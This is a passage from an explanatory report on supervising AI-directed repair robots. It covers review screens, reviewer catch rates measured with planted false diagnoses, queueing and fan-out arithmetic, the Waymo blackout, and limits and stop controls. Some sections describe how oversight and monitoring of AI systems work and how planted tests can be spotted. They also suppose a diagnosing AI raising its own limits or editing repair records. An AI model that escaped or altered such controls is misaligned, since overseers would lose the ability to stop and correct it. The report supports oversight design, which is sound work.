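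Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But the researchers didn't test whether people who use the template catch more mistakes, and they list evaluating the effectiveness of oversight as an open challenge.

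### A review screen for one switch

Suppose the diagnosing system in the invented hall proposes replacing switch 12 because one of its links, link 31, still has errors after three milder repairs. The review screen could look like this, with invented readings.

| Part of the screen | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Replace switch 12. Reseating, cleaning and a new cable didn't clear the errors on link 31. |
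| Evidence for the diagnosis | Switch 12's error counter recorded 4,000 errors on link 31 in the past hour. |
| Evidence against it | The switch's other 95 links show no errors. Switch 12 received as many packets on link 31 as the other end sent. |
| Other explanations | A broken error counter, a wrong setting, or no fault at all. Nobody has checked the settings. |
| Machines the robot will touch | Switch 12, with its 96 links, and 14 cables that belong to switch 11. |
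| How to undo it | Put the old switch back, which takes 25 minutes. The links stay down until then. |
| Time left to decide | The link can wait until 16:00. If nobody answers by then, switch 12 stays in place. |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, or order another test. |

The matching packet counts suggest that no data is going missing and that the error counter may be broken. A supervisor who sees these counts should order another test, but one who sees only the proposal would probably approve it, because three failed repairs make a broken switch seem plausible.

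Listing other possible causes guards against a diagnosing system that attributes faults to hardware too readily. *TSGuard* (2025) describes a case in which software couldn't open a network device. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated a hardware failure as the most likely cause, but the actual cause was that a user had named the wrong device in a setting. A robot acting on that diagnosis might have replaced a working part.

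The list should also include "no fault at all." In *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study of a commercial diagnostic product, the coding agent Codex had to explain an incident that had never happened. It found connection errors in the logs and blamed them on a program restart 74 minutes earlier.

The readings should come directly from the machines, and a separate program should select the evidence against the diagnosis. Otherwise the diagnosing system could repeat its mistake in every row, much like the green ticks in Magentic-UI. The screen should also state what nobody has checked, since people can take a blank space to mean that nothing is wrong. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see what the agent had failed to find, and some wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting its suggestion.

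For a switch, the screen could hide the recommendation until the supervisor has answered a question, such as whether the packet counts match. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they accept an answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing such functions as a way to reduce over-reliance. The question would add a minute, which is worthwhile for a switch but would be tedious for every reseat.

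Nobody has tested this screen. *JustDiag!* also proposes showing evidence and alternatives, but warns that people could still trust a wrong diagnosis too much. The operator should measure the catch rate with the old screen and the new one before assuming that the new one helps.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

A good screen does little to help someone who no longer knows what the readings mean. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983) is the classic account of this problem. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. One of the 12 people they interviewed felt that relying on AI was making their coding skills "rusty".

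Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy at several medical centres as evidence that working with AI can erode doctors' skills. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the decline. Neither it nor the interviews can show how quickly a data-centre technician would lose the ability to diagnose a link, but it would be surprising if years without practice had no effect.

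Supervisors also learn little from ordinary approvals, because even a needless replacement looks like a success. The hall should therefore test removed switches and tell the supervisor what was wrong with them, if anything. Supervisors could diagnose a few old cases each week from the raw readings, before seeing the AI system's answer or the confirmed cause. Spending some shifts on manual repairs would help them recognise faults that the readings show poorly.

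Talks about past accidents probably won't be enough, given what Wu and colleagues found about people who knew of incidents. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals and showing people how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. These ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test them.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted mistakes

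An operator can't learn the catch rate from ordinary approvals, because it doesn't know which approved proposals were wrong. It can find out by planting false diagnoses, which are proposals that it knows to be wrong, among the real ones:

1. Pick a healthy switch and write a false diagnosis for it, based on a mistake that the system has really made, such as trusting a broken error counter.
2. Block the order in software, so that no robot moves even if the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's test, only the text of the request changed, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.
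3. Put the proposal in the normal queue. Vary the timing, and include the end of long shifts.
4. Record the decision, then remove the proposal from the repair statistics so that it doesn't distort the system's measured precision.

Reviewers should know that tests happen but not which proposals are tests. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on manipulative website designs, people oversaw an AI agent on eight tasks without knowing what the researchers were studying. They approved the agent's actions by letting a playback continue and objected by skipping it, which is close to monitoring with veto. A hall that uses prior approval should also require a yes or no answer in its tests, because people could catch mistakes at different rates under the two arrangements.

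If reviewers refuse 36 of 60 planted proposals, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 71%. This comes from the Wilson formula, which suits small samples:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share refused (0.6), n is the number of planted proposals (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 370 planted proposals.

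Under the earlier assumptions, the invented hall produces about six cable and switch proposals a day. If one in ten of the proposals that reviewers see is planted, collecting 60 planted proposals takes about three months. Planting more would be quicker, but reviewers who see a false diagnosis every few hours may become more suspicious than usual. The formula also treats the 60 decisions as independent. If five reviewers handle 12 each, and one catches everything while another catches almost nothing, the true uncertainty is larger and the average does not show that one reviewer needs help.

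### Reviewers who learn to spot the test

Reviewers may start to recognise planted proposals, perhaps because they always arrive on a Monday or concern switches that carry no traffic. The measured catch rate then rises while real mistakes still get through. Someone outside the review team should write the planted proposals, using complete repair histories and realistic readings. At the end of each trial, the operator can ask reviewers which proposals they suspected were planted. Revealing the planted ones sooner would give reviewers useful feedback but also teach them what the tests look like.

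Reviewers' results on planted mistakes can be checked against their results on real ones. Suppose that over a year, tests of removed switches and of switches whose replacement a reviewer refused reveal 20 wrong proposals. If reviewers had refused only 5 of those 20 (25%) but caught 60% of the planted ones, the planted cases are probably too easy or too recognisable.

### Counting good repairs that reviewers refuse

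A reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the test also needs proposals that are known to be correct. These can be old cases in which an inspection confirmed the fault, presented in the same way as the false ones. If reviewers refuse 3 of 60, the wrong-refusal rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 14%. Because some test proposals are correct, a reviewer who spots a test still has to work out whether the diagnosis is right.

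Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which someone has to pick out signs of a problem from everything else. Signal detection theory offers a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell wrong proposals from correct ones from a general readiness to refuse:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-refusal rate)

In this formula, z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. A reviewer who refuses 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of correct ones has a d′ of about 1.9. A reviewer who refuses 90% of wrong proposals and 27% of correct ones has about the same d′. On the theory's usual assumptions, the second reviewer is no better at telling wrong proposals from correct ones, only more willing to refuse. Better evidence or training should raise d′, whereas an instruction to "be more careful" may just produce more refusals.

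Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so their d′ is unknown. It does report that its automatic check, a separate AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through, so adding human review would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An operator who measures a catch rate as low as 13.6% should first try to improve the screen and the training, then measure again. If the rate stays low, an independent automatic check may stop more wrong repairs than another reviewer would, provided it doesn't share the diagnosing system's sources of error. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. In the hall, that would mean keeping a reviewer for switch replacements alongside any automatic check.

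## Working out how many machines one person can oversee

A reviewer who catches most mistakes still can't stop one quickly if the proposal waits in a queue for an hour, and a growing queue gives the reviewer a reason to rush. An operator therefore needs to know the fleet's fan-out, the number of machines one person can oversee with acceptable performance.

### The simple estimate and why it is too high

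Interaction time is how long a person has to spend on a machine to get it working well again. Neglect time is how long the person can then leave it alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. While one machine works by itself, the person can attend to others, and the number of others that fit into the gap is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the original machine gives:

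fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each repair robot in the invented hall works for 57 minutes before it gets stuck, and a supervisor needs three minutes to get it working again. The supervisor could help 19 other robots in those 57 minutes, so one person could apparently oversee all 20.

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo point out that this assumes the supervisor returns to each robot exactly when its performance reaches the minimum, leaves as soon as performance is good enough again, and never gets distracted. Real supervisors rarely behave like that, and they also need time to switch between robots. If the hall's supervisor spends an extra minute working out what a stuck robot was trying to do, the estimate falls from 20 robots to 15.

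The formula also assumes that no two robots are stuck at the same time. Twenty robots that each need three minutes of help an hour take up the operator's whole hour, and whenever two are stuck at once, one has to wait. If working times and repair times both vary randomly around their averages, a stuck robot in the hall waits about nine minutes for its three minutes of help. With ten robots, the wait is about two minutes.

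Another problem, according to *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), is that neglect time mixes up how long the robot can really manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the more the person misjudges that ability, the further the actual fan-out falls below the limit. A supervisor who trusts the hall's robots for only 27 minutes will check each one about twice as often as necessary, which leaves time for ten robots instead of 20. One who trusts them for 90 minutes will find some that have been stuck for half an hour. In the paper's study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

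### Experiments with shared fleets

Whetten and colleagues tested what happens when two people share a fleet. They asked 48 people to search simulated buildings for explosives, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six bomb-sniffing robots, which needed close attention. Others had these plus eight mine-sweeping robots, which could search an area by themselves but sometimes got stuck on obstacles.

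With six robots available, people working alone actively controlled only about 3.5 at a time, and people in pairs controlled about 2.2 each. But working in pairs lightened the workload. With the fleet of 14, people in pairs answered 42% more of the questions a simulated commander sent them during the search, and reported 36% less mental activity and 27% less time pressure. Three-quarters of those working alone felt at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69% of those in pairs rated their success as satisfactory or better.

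The researchers conclude that a lower fan-out doesn't have to mean worse performance. That is true of the whole team, but a pair found an average of 30.5 mines, only 9% more than the 28 a single person found, partly because the easy mines near the doors went first. For oversight, the pair's spare attention could be worth more than the extra mines, since a supervisor with time to answer questions probably also has time to read the evidence against a diagnosis. The participants were novices with 20 to 30 minutes of training, though, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a control room.

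A supervisor's other duties matter too. In *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*, Dahiya (2023) had 39 people monitor four or nine robots while other tasks interrupted them. Their performance depended mainly on the number of robots. Interruptions unrelated to the robots barely affected performance but made the work feel significantly harder. If a hall also has its supervisor answer the phones on quiet nights, performance may not drop at first.

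The studies that Whetten and colleagues review range from two or three people for a single robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots, so fleets much larger than this are hard to judge. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) describes a simulation with 100 robots and ten supervisors, in which software gave each robot a priority score and sent help to the robots with the highest scores. But the supervisors were algorithms, which don't get tired or confused. In the physical version, two people helped four robot arms.

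### Adding waiting time

The supervisor in the invented hall mostly reviews proposals, so the useful measure is how long each proposal waits. Without the second test, the hall's diagnosing system sends 345 reports a day. If each takes four minutes to review (another invented figure), the reviews take 1,380 of the day's 1,440 minutes, and one reviewer is busy 96% of the time. By the simple estimate, one reviewer is just enough, because the fan-out is about 52,000 links and the hall has 50,000.

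Yet the average report would wait about 92 minutes before the reviewer opened it. The standard formula for a queue with one reviewer is:

average wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. When u is 0.958, the fraction is 23, and 23 × 4 minutes is 92 minutes.

| Arrangement in the invented hall | Reports a day | Share of time each reviewer is busy | Average wait |
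|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all reports | 345 | 96% | 92 minutes |
| Two reviewers, all reports | 345 | 48% | 1.2 minutes |
| One reviewer, only reports that the second test confirms | 95 | 26% | 1.4 minutes |

A second reviewer cuts the wait sharply because a report then waits only when both reviewers are busy. The second test cuts the wait nearly as much with one reviewer, but it wrongly clears five real faults a day.

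These figures assume that reports arrive independently and at random, at the same average rate day and night. They also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, that reviewers take reports in order of arrival, and that somebody is always at the desk. If every review took exactly four minutes, the wait for the single reviewer would be half as long, at 46 minutes.

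A reviewer who is busy 96% of the time has almost no margin. If reviews took 12 seconds longer on average, the work would no longer fit in the day and the queue would grow without limit. At the $600 an hour assumed earlier for an idle AI cluster, the 92-minute wait costs $920, which is more than reviewing a switch replacement saves.

"One reviewer" here means one desk staffed around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so staffing the desk takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

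### When thousands of machines ask at once

All of these averages depend on faults being independent, which they aren't on the worst days. Suppose a cooling fault makes 5,000 of the hall's links start losing data at once. At four minutes per report, two reviewers working without a break would need about 167 hours, or a week, to get through the reports. If the usual 345 reports a day keep arriving, clearing the backlog would take about 13 days.

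The second test doesn't help this time, because overheated links do lose data and the test would confirm most of the reports. If nobody intervened, the robots would spend days reseating transceivers that only need cooler air.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, operated about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But in some cases a car sends a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the intersection until someone answers, which is a form of what this report calls prior approval.

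Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, gives the sequence:

- **12 p.m.** The first signals were out. For several hours the cars crossed dark intersections without notable trouble.
- **About 3 p.m.** Waymo began calling cars back to its depots because its own buildings had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.** Confirmation requests rose far above their usual number. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars sat at dark intersections, which added to the congestion.
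- **About 5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspended the service and sped up the recall.
- **The next day.** Service resumed, except where the power was still out.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from that week, adds that the company told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. It also says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The backlog therefore came from the minority of cases in which a car asked for help.

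Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars must have stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, was counting stops rather than cars when it later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The total also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from unanswered requests. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count.

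SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. The surge also slowed Waymo's responses on its hotline for emergency workers. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. While they waited, they could not use the hotline to tell Waymo which car to move first.

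### What the critics said and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power.

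Some experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo attributed the problem to the number of requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggested a further cause, which he labelled as speculation: if a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow far longer than a staff shortage would explain. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. He also asked what a car does while it waits, since pulling over is very different from stopping in a traffic lane.

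Waymo replied that its cars handled most dark signals well and that the scale of the outage was unusual. It had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, when its fleet was much smaller. In the January filing, it maintained that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. At a city hearing in March 2026, however, a Waymo representative said of the emergency hotline, "we did not perform well".

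Koopman's criticism fits the timeline. Waymo had known about dark signals since noon, and it took nearly an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. It is less clear that stopping at noon would have been right, since the cars were still handling the dark signals then and a suspension would have stranded passengers. An alarm on the number of requests would have made it clear by about 5 p.m. that the service should stop, and Waymo has since added one.

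The company also changed the software so that it can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there now need less help at dark traffic signals. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, made a stronger claim in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

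Waymo dealt with the overload by dropping prior approval for this action. That may well be reasonable after 7,000 crossings, but an agent had confirmed some of those. To justify the change, we would need to know how often agents told a car not to go, and neither the filing nor the blog post gives that number. Human confirmation can also fail. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car wrong information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

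### What the companies have disclosed about staffing

On 9 January, Waymo refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) then reported that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines.

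That is roughly 43 cars per agent. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, the agents could keep up only if each car needed less than about 84 seconds of help per hour. That is plausible on a normal day, because agents only answer requests from the cars and don't watch them. In a blackout, a car might meet several dark signals within a few minutes. The figure of 70 agents is from February, and the number working on the night of the blackout may have been different. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it has per operating car or when it would have more capacity.

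Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out the neglect time, so they cannot check whether the companies' staffing is adequate.

### Ways to handle a surge, and what they cost

Grouping requests with a common cause saves the most work. If the hall's software detects that all 5,000 links are in rows served by one cooling unit, a supervisor can treat them as a single incident, fixing the cooling and keeping the robots away from the links. Waymo's blackout marking does much the same for intersections. But if the grouping is wrong, one mistaken decision affects all 5,000 links. Grouping can also hide unrelated faults. On an ordinary day, about 10 of those 5,000 links would be broken for other reasons, so the software should retest all the links once the cooling works.

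Ordering requests by risk makes the less urgent ones wait longer, though it doesn't shorten the queue. A network switch that carries emergency calls should come before a link with a spare, and a car in front of an ambulance should come before one in a quiet side street. Dahiya developed a method that calculates a priority for each robot separately, which keeps it fast for large fleets, and in simulations it came close to the best possible allocation. Scoring each machine separately works less well when machines get in each other's way, because a robotaxi that looks unimportant might be blocking five others. Low-priority requests can also wait forever, so they need a time limit after which they move up or expire.

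Extra staff help with moderate surges. Whetten and colleagues found in a second, purely simulated study that teams may do better when people work below full capacity, which supports paying two reviewers to be busy half the time. But no realistic reserve could handle the cooling fault, because clearing 5,000 reports within an hour would take 333 reviewers. On-call staff are cheaper than a permanent reserve, but they need time to arrive and regular practice to be useful.

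The length of the queue matters less if machines have a safe default while they wait. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if they get no answer, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. A flapping link can stay as it is, but an overheating switch may have to shut down, taking 96 links with it. The next section covers how to design these defaults.

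The remaining option is to have the fleet do less. Waymo did this when it suspended its service, and it lost a Saturday night's fares. The hall could stop issuing new repair orders once, say, 15 reports are waiting, which is half an hour's work for two reviewers. A queue that long would almost never form by chance on an ordinary day, so false alarms would be rare. A full day's pause would leave about 90 real faults unrepaired. The order to cut back should go out early, since machines can need help while they withdraw. For example, a robotaxi on its way to the depot may have to cross several more dark intersections.

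Operators can rehearse all of this. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley co-wrote a paper urging regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reported. The hall could run a simpler version by replaying 5,000 old reports into a copy of the review queue and timing how long the staff take to find the common cause.

### Legal limits on machines per supervisor

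Markey's office found no U.S. federal standards for remote assistance. California came close to setting a ratio. According to analyses from the California Legislature, an early version of Senate Bill 1246 required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles, and lawmakers later loosened this to one for every five. Even the looser rule would have required 200 people on duty for 1,000 cars in San Francisco, nearly three times Waymo's worldwide total.

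Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) summarizes the bill without mentioning a ratio. It lists rules on remote drivers' location and licensing, technicians who can go to the scene of an incident, notice to local governments when a whole system fails, and local penalties for blocking emergency operations. A robotaxi company would need to check the enacted text to confirm that the ratio was removed.

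California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted separate rules in April 2026. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, they set licensing and training standards for remote staff and let the department restrict a fleet's size, speed, locations and driving weather when public safety requires it. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to The Robot Report. A company whose hotline keeps dispatchers on hold would struggle to meet that deadline by phone, so the rule encourages companies to handle these messages automatically.

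The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, called the one-to-three ratio arbitrary in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. Queueing arithmetic partly supports the objection. If two halls like the invented one each have one reviewer for 345 reports a day, the average wait is 92 minutes. If they pool their reports and reviewers, the ratio stays the same but the wait falls to 45 minutes. A fixed ratio also doesn't account for how often the machines need help, and one person for every five cars could be too few if all five stop at once.

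A limit on waiting time, with a separate test for surges, would be closer to what matters than a fixed ratio. Waymo opposes even a standard for how quickly its customer support answers passengers, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars improve. That is a better argument against a fixed ratio than against a time limit, which a company could meet with fewer people as its cars improved. But an inspector can check a ratio by counting staff, whereas checking a time limit requires response records that only the company holds.

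## Setting limits and stop controls outside the AI system

Whatever the staffing rules, supervisors need time to notice that a fleet is doing something wrong, and the robots keep working in the meantime. Limits on the fleet reduce the damage the robots can do before anyone notices.

These limits belong in software or hardware that the diagnosing system can't change, because even an honest mistake could lead it to raise them. If the system in the invented hall wrongly concluded that 2,000 links were about to fail, the apparent emergency would seem to justify higher limits, and the system might well raise them, if it could, when they were most needed.

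The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, takes the same approach to limits that protect people. The manufacturer sets the limits of a machine's safety functions when assessing the machine's risks. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

### How many wrong repairs happen before a halt

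A simple estimate shows what a limit has to achieve:

wrong actions before a halt = action rate × time to notice and stop × share wrong

Suppose the robots in the invented hall reseat 60 transceivers an hour without the second test, and 72.5% of the reseats are on healthy links. If the supervisor takes half an hour to notice and stop them, they will have made about 22 wrong reseats (60 × 0.5 × 0.725). A limit of 10 reseats an hour would reduce this to about 4.

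At the earlier invented cost of $50 per wrong reseat, the limit saves only about $900. For switch replacements at $20,000 each, the same counts would cost $435,000 without the limit and $72,500 with it. The hall therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of repair.

The estimate leaves out repairs already under way. If each reseat takes five minutes, five robots are busy at any moment. Letting those five finish after the stop adds about four wrong reseats, as many as the slower fleet would make in the whole half-hour.

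It also assumes that the supervisor notices equally quickly at either speed, which may not be true. The supervisor may notice only after complaints pile up, say after the 22nd needless interruption. The slower fleet would reach that number after three hours and do just as much harm. A lower rate helps only if a person or an independent program checks the repairs at fixed times.

### A control at each point in the repair

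Before a command reaches a machine, an access system separate from the diagnosing system can check it against a list of the repairs that the diagnosing system may request on that machine. In the invented hall, the access system could let the diagnosing system reseat any transceiver but replace a switch only after three milder repairs have failed. This prevents a false diagnosis from leading straight to the most drastic repair. The drawback is that a switch that has plainly died has to wait until a person grants an exception. The diagnosing system must not be able to edit the record of earlier repairs, because a false entry would authorise the replacement.

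A cap on simultaneous actions limits how much the fleet can take out of service at once. It should count links instead of jobs, since ten reseats interrupt ten links and ten switch replacements can interrupt 960. With a cap of 100 links, the fleet could replace one switch and reseat four transceivers elsewhere at the same time. The count also has to include links that the traffic software and the supplier's update software have taken down. AWS added a related limit to its load balancers after the October 2025 outage.

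A cap on interrupted links makes some good repairs wait for others. Operators can reduce these delays by not counting links that are already dead, since a robot can't interrupt those. But they must use an independent traffic measurement to identify dead links. If they relied on the diagnosing system, a false report about a healthy switch would make it seem that removing the switch would interrupt nothing.

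A cap on how many links can be interrupted at once doesn't stop a mistake that is repeated one or two links at a time. Two robots that take five minutes per job can reseat 576 transceivers a day without interrupting more than two links at once. A rate limit limits the total by restricting how many repairs can start in an hour. With the second test in place, the invented hall has about four jobs an hour, and would exceed a limit of ten by chance in only about one hour in 380. Without the test, it has 345 jobs a day and the limit allows 240, so the backlog would grow by 105 a day, which is itself a useful warning.

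The same limit can delay a correct, urgent repair. Suppose vibration from building work loosens 60 transceivers, and reseating is the right response. The robots could finish in one hour at 60 reseats an hour, but need six hours at 10 an hour. If an AI cluster sits idle at $600 an hour until the last link works, the five extra hours cost $3,000. The limit would have to prevent more than three half-hour runs of wrong reseats to offset that. A supervisor should therefore be able to lift the limit for a named list of links and a fixed time, after checking a few of them. The diagnosing system shouldn't be able to lift it by labelling a repair urgent, since the label could be part of the mistake.

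Before a fleet applies the same repair to many machines, it can try the repair on a few. Reseating all 96 transceivers on a switch as a precaution is a good candidate for such a trial. If a new gripper cracks one connector in ten, five trial reseats would miss the defect 59% of the time, and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The main drawback is delay, because each stage of the trial needs its own check, and checking for an intermittent fault took about 18 hours in the earlier example. A separate program should pick the trial links at random. If the diagnosing system picked the links it had diagnosed with the most confidence, the trial would provide little evidence about the doubtful cases.

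A physical interlock at the robot blocks movement unless some condition holds. The European Union rules describe one for movable guards, such as a gate around a machine. Dangerous movement can't start until the gate is closed, and opening the gate triggers a stop. If somebody could reach the machine before it stops moving, the gate must also stay locked until the danger is over. A missing or broken part must also prevent dangerous movement from starting or trigger a stop.

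In the hall, a gate at the end of each aisle could directly cut power to the robots' motors when opened. All work in the aisle would then stop whenever a technician entered, and a dirty contact on the gate could stop it needlessly. These interruptions are annoying enough to tempt people to bypass the gate, so the rules require guards that aren't easy to bypass. The AI system shouldn't be able to override the gate either, even when its cameras show an empty aisle, because they could miss someone kneeling behind a rack.

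The last control halts repairs automatically when too many fail verification. It shouldn't rely on the success rate alone, because needless repairs of healthy links raised that rate to about 90% in the earlier example. With the second test in place, only about 65% of reseats would pass, so the halt would be more likely to trigger when the diagnosis was better.

It is more useful to count how many links worked before the robot arrived and are dead afterwards, and how often the robot finds no fault when it checks again just before touching anything. Intermittent faults will cause some of the no-fault cases.

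Suppose repairs in the hall halt when two working links fail within 20 repairs. If robots normally damage one working link per 500 repairs, fewer than one in a thousand runs of 20 repairs would trigger a false halt. If a bent gripper damages one per five repairs, the halt comes after about ten repairs. The fleet needs a fast check like this as well as the long one for intermittent faults, because at 10 repairs an hour it would finish 180 before the first 18-hour result came in. The diagnosing system shouldn't do the counting, because it would be evaluating its own orders.

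### Choosing how much to stop

A supervisor who sees something wrong also has to decide how much of the fleet to stop.

| What stops | When it fits, in the invented hall | What carries on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | Robot 7 has a bent gripper | The other 19 robots | If the scheduler sent a bad order, it may send the same order to robot 8 |
| One kind of action | Switch replacements go wrong after a software update | Reseating and cleaning | The stop may miss a second system that can order the same action |
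| One site | A cooling fault makes 5,000 links look broken | Repairs in other halls | Real faults at the site wait |
| The whole fleet | The AI model misdiagnoses links in every hall | Manual repairs | Faults pile up everywhere at once |

When the cause is known, the smallest stop that covers it is best. When it isn't, it makes sense to stop too much at first and then narrow the stop, as AWS's engineers did when they froze their DNS software worldwide, because some delay is better than letting the damage continue.

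The screen should also distinguish between pausing and freezing. A paused robot finishes its job and accepts no more, while a frozen robot stops moving at once. A pause is usually enough after a bad diagnosis, but operators need to freeze robots when a person is in danger. The difference matters even more for robotaxis, because freezing a whole fleet would leave cars standing in traffic, as happened on a smaller scale during San Francisco's blackout.

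Some machines can't safely stop alone. If two robots are lifting a switch together and only one freezes, the other could twist it out of their grip. For machines designed to work together, European Union rules require stop controls that can also stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous.

The diagnosing system can be allowed to request a stop, because a false stop causes little more than delay, but it should never be able to cancel one.

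### Lost connections, half-finished repairs and restarts

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can be left without creating further danger. For a repair robot this is usually standing still with the brakes on, but the right response to a lost connection depends on how far the repair has got:

- If the gripper hasn't touched anything, the robot stops where it is.
- If the gripper has closed but the transceiver is still in its socket, the robot opens the gripper and stays put.
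- If the transceiver is out, the robot pushes it back in, which takes seconds and may restore the link.
- If a switch is halfway out of the rack, the robot holds it in place and calls a technician.

In the last case, cutting the power would be a mistake if it made the arm drop the switch. Under the European Union rules, a power or network failure must not create a hazard, and nothing the machine holds may fall. One solution is a brake that a spring closes when the power fails, so holding the load needs no electricity.

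The robot must also detect when it has lost contact. The rules for remote-controlled machinery require an automatic stop if no confirming signal arrives within a set time. The hall's robots could receive a signal every second and stop after missing three. A shorter limit would stop them at every brief network problem, and a longer one would let them keep working unsupervised. The stop command also needs a separate route, because these robots repair the network that may carry their signals.

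An emergency stop has to override the listed procedures for ending a task in an orderly way. If a technician presses the red button because a hand is caught, the robot must not push the transceiver back in before stopping. The rules allow necessary protective movements, such as opening the gripper.

Restarting carries its own risks. A technician may still be behind a rack, and orders from before the stop may be out of date. Releasing the emergency stop may only permit a restart and must not cause one. For machines in automatic mode, the European Union rules allow restarts without a person if this creates no hazard, but the hall would do better to require one after any stop for a suspected mistake. A cautious restart could go like this:

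1. A technician confirms where each robot is and what it is holding, and finishes or reverses any half-done repair.
2. The scheduler deletes every order from before the stop, and the monitoring software tests the links again.
3. One robot starts with reseats only, at a low rate.
4. The supervisor restores the other robots and repairs in stages, once the first results hold.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

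A programmed safe response works only if the machine correctly identifies its situation. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators and the media.

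Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). What followed was much worse, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes:

1. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman.
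2. She fell out of view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.
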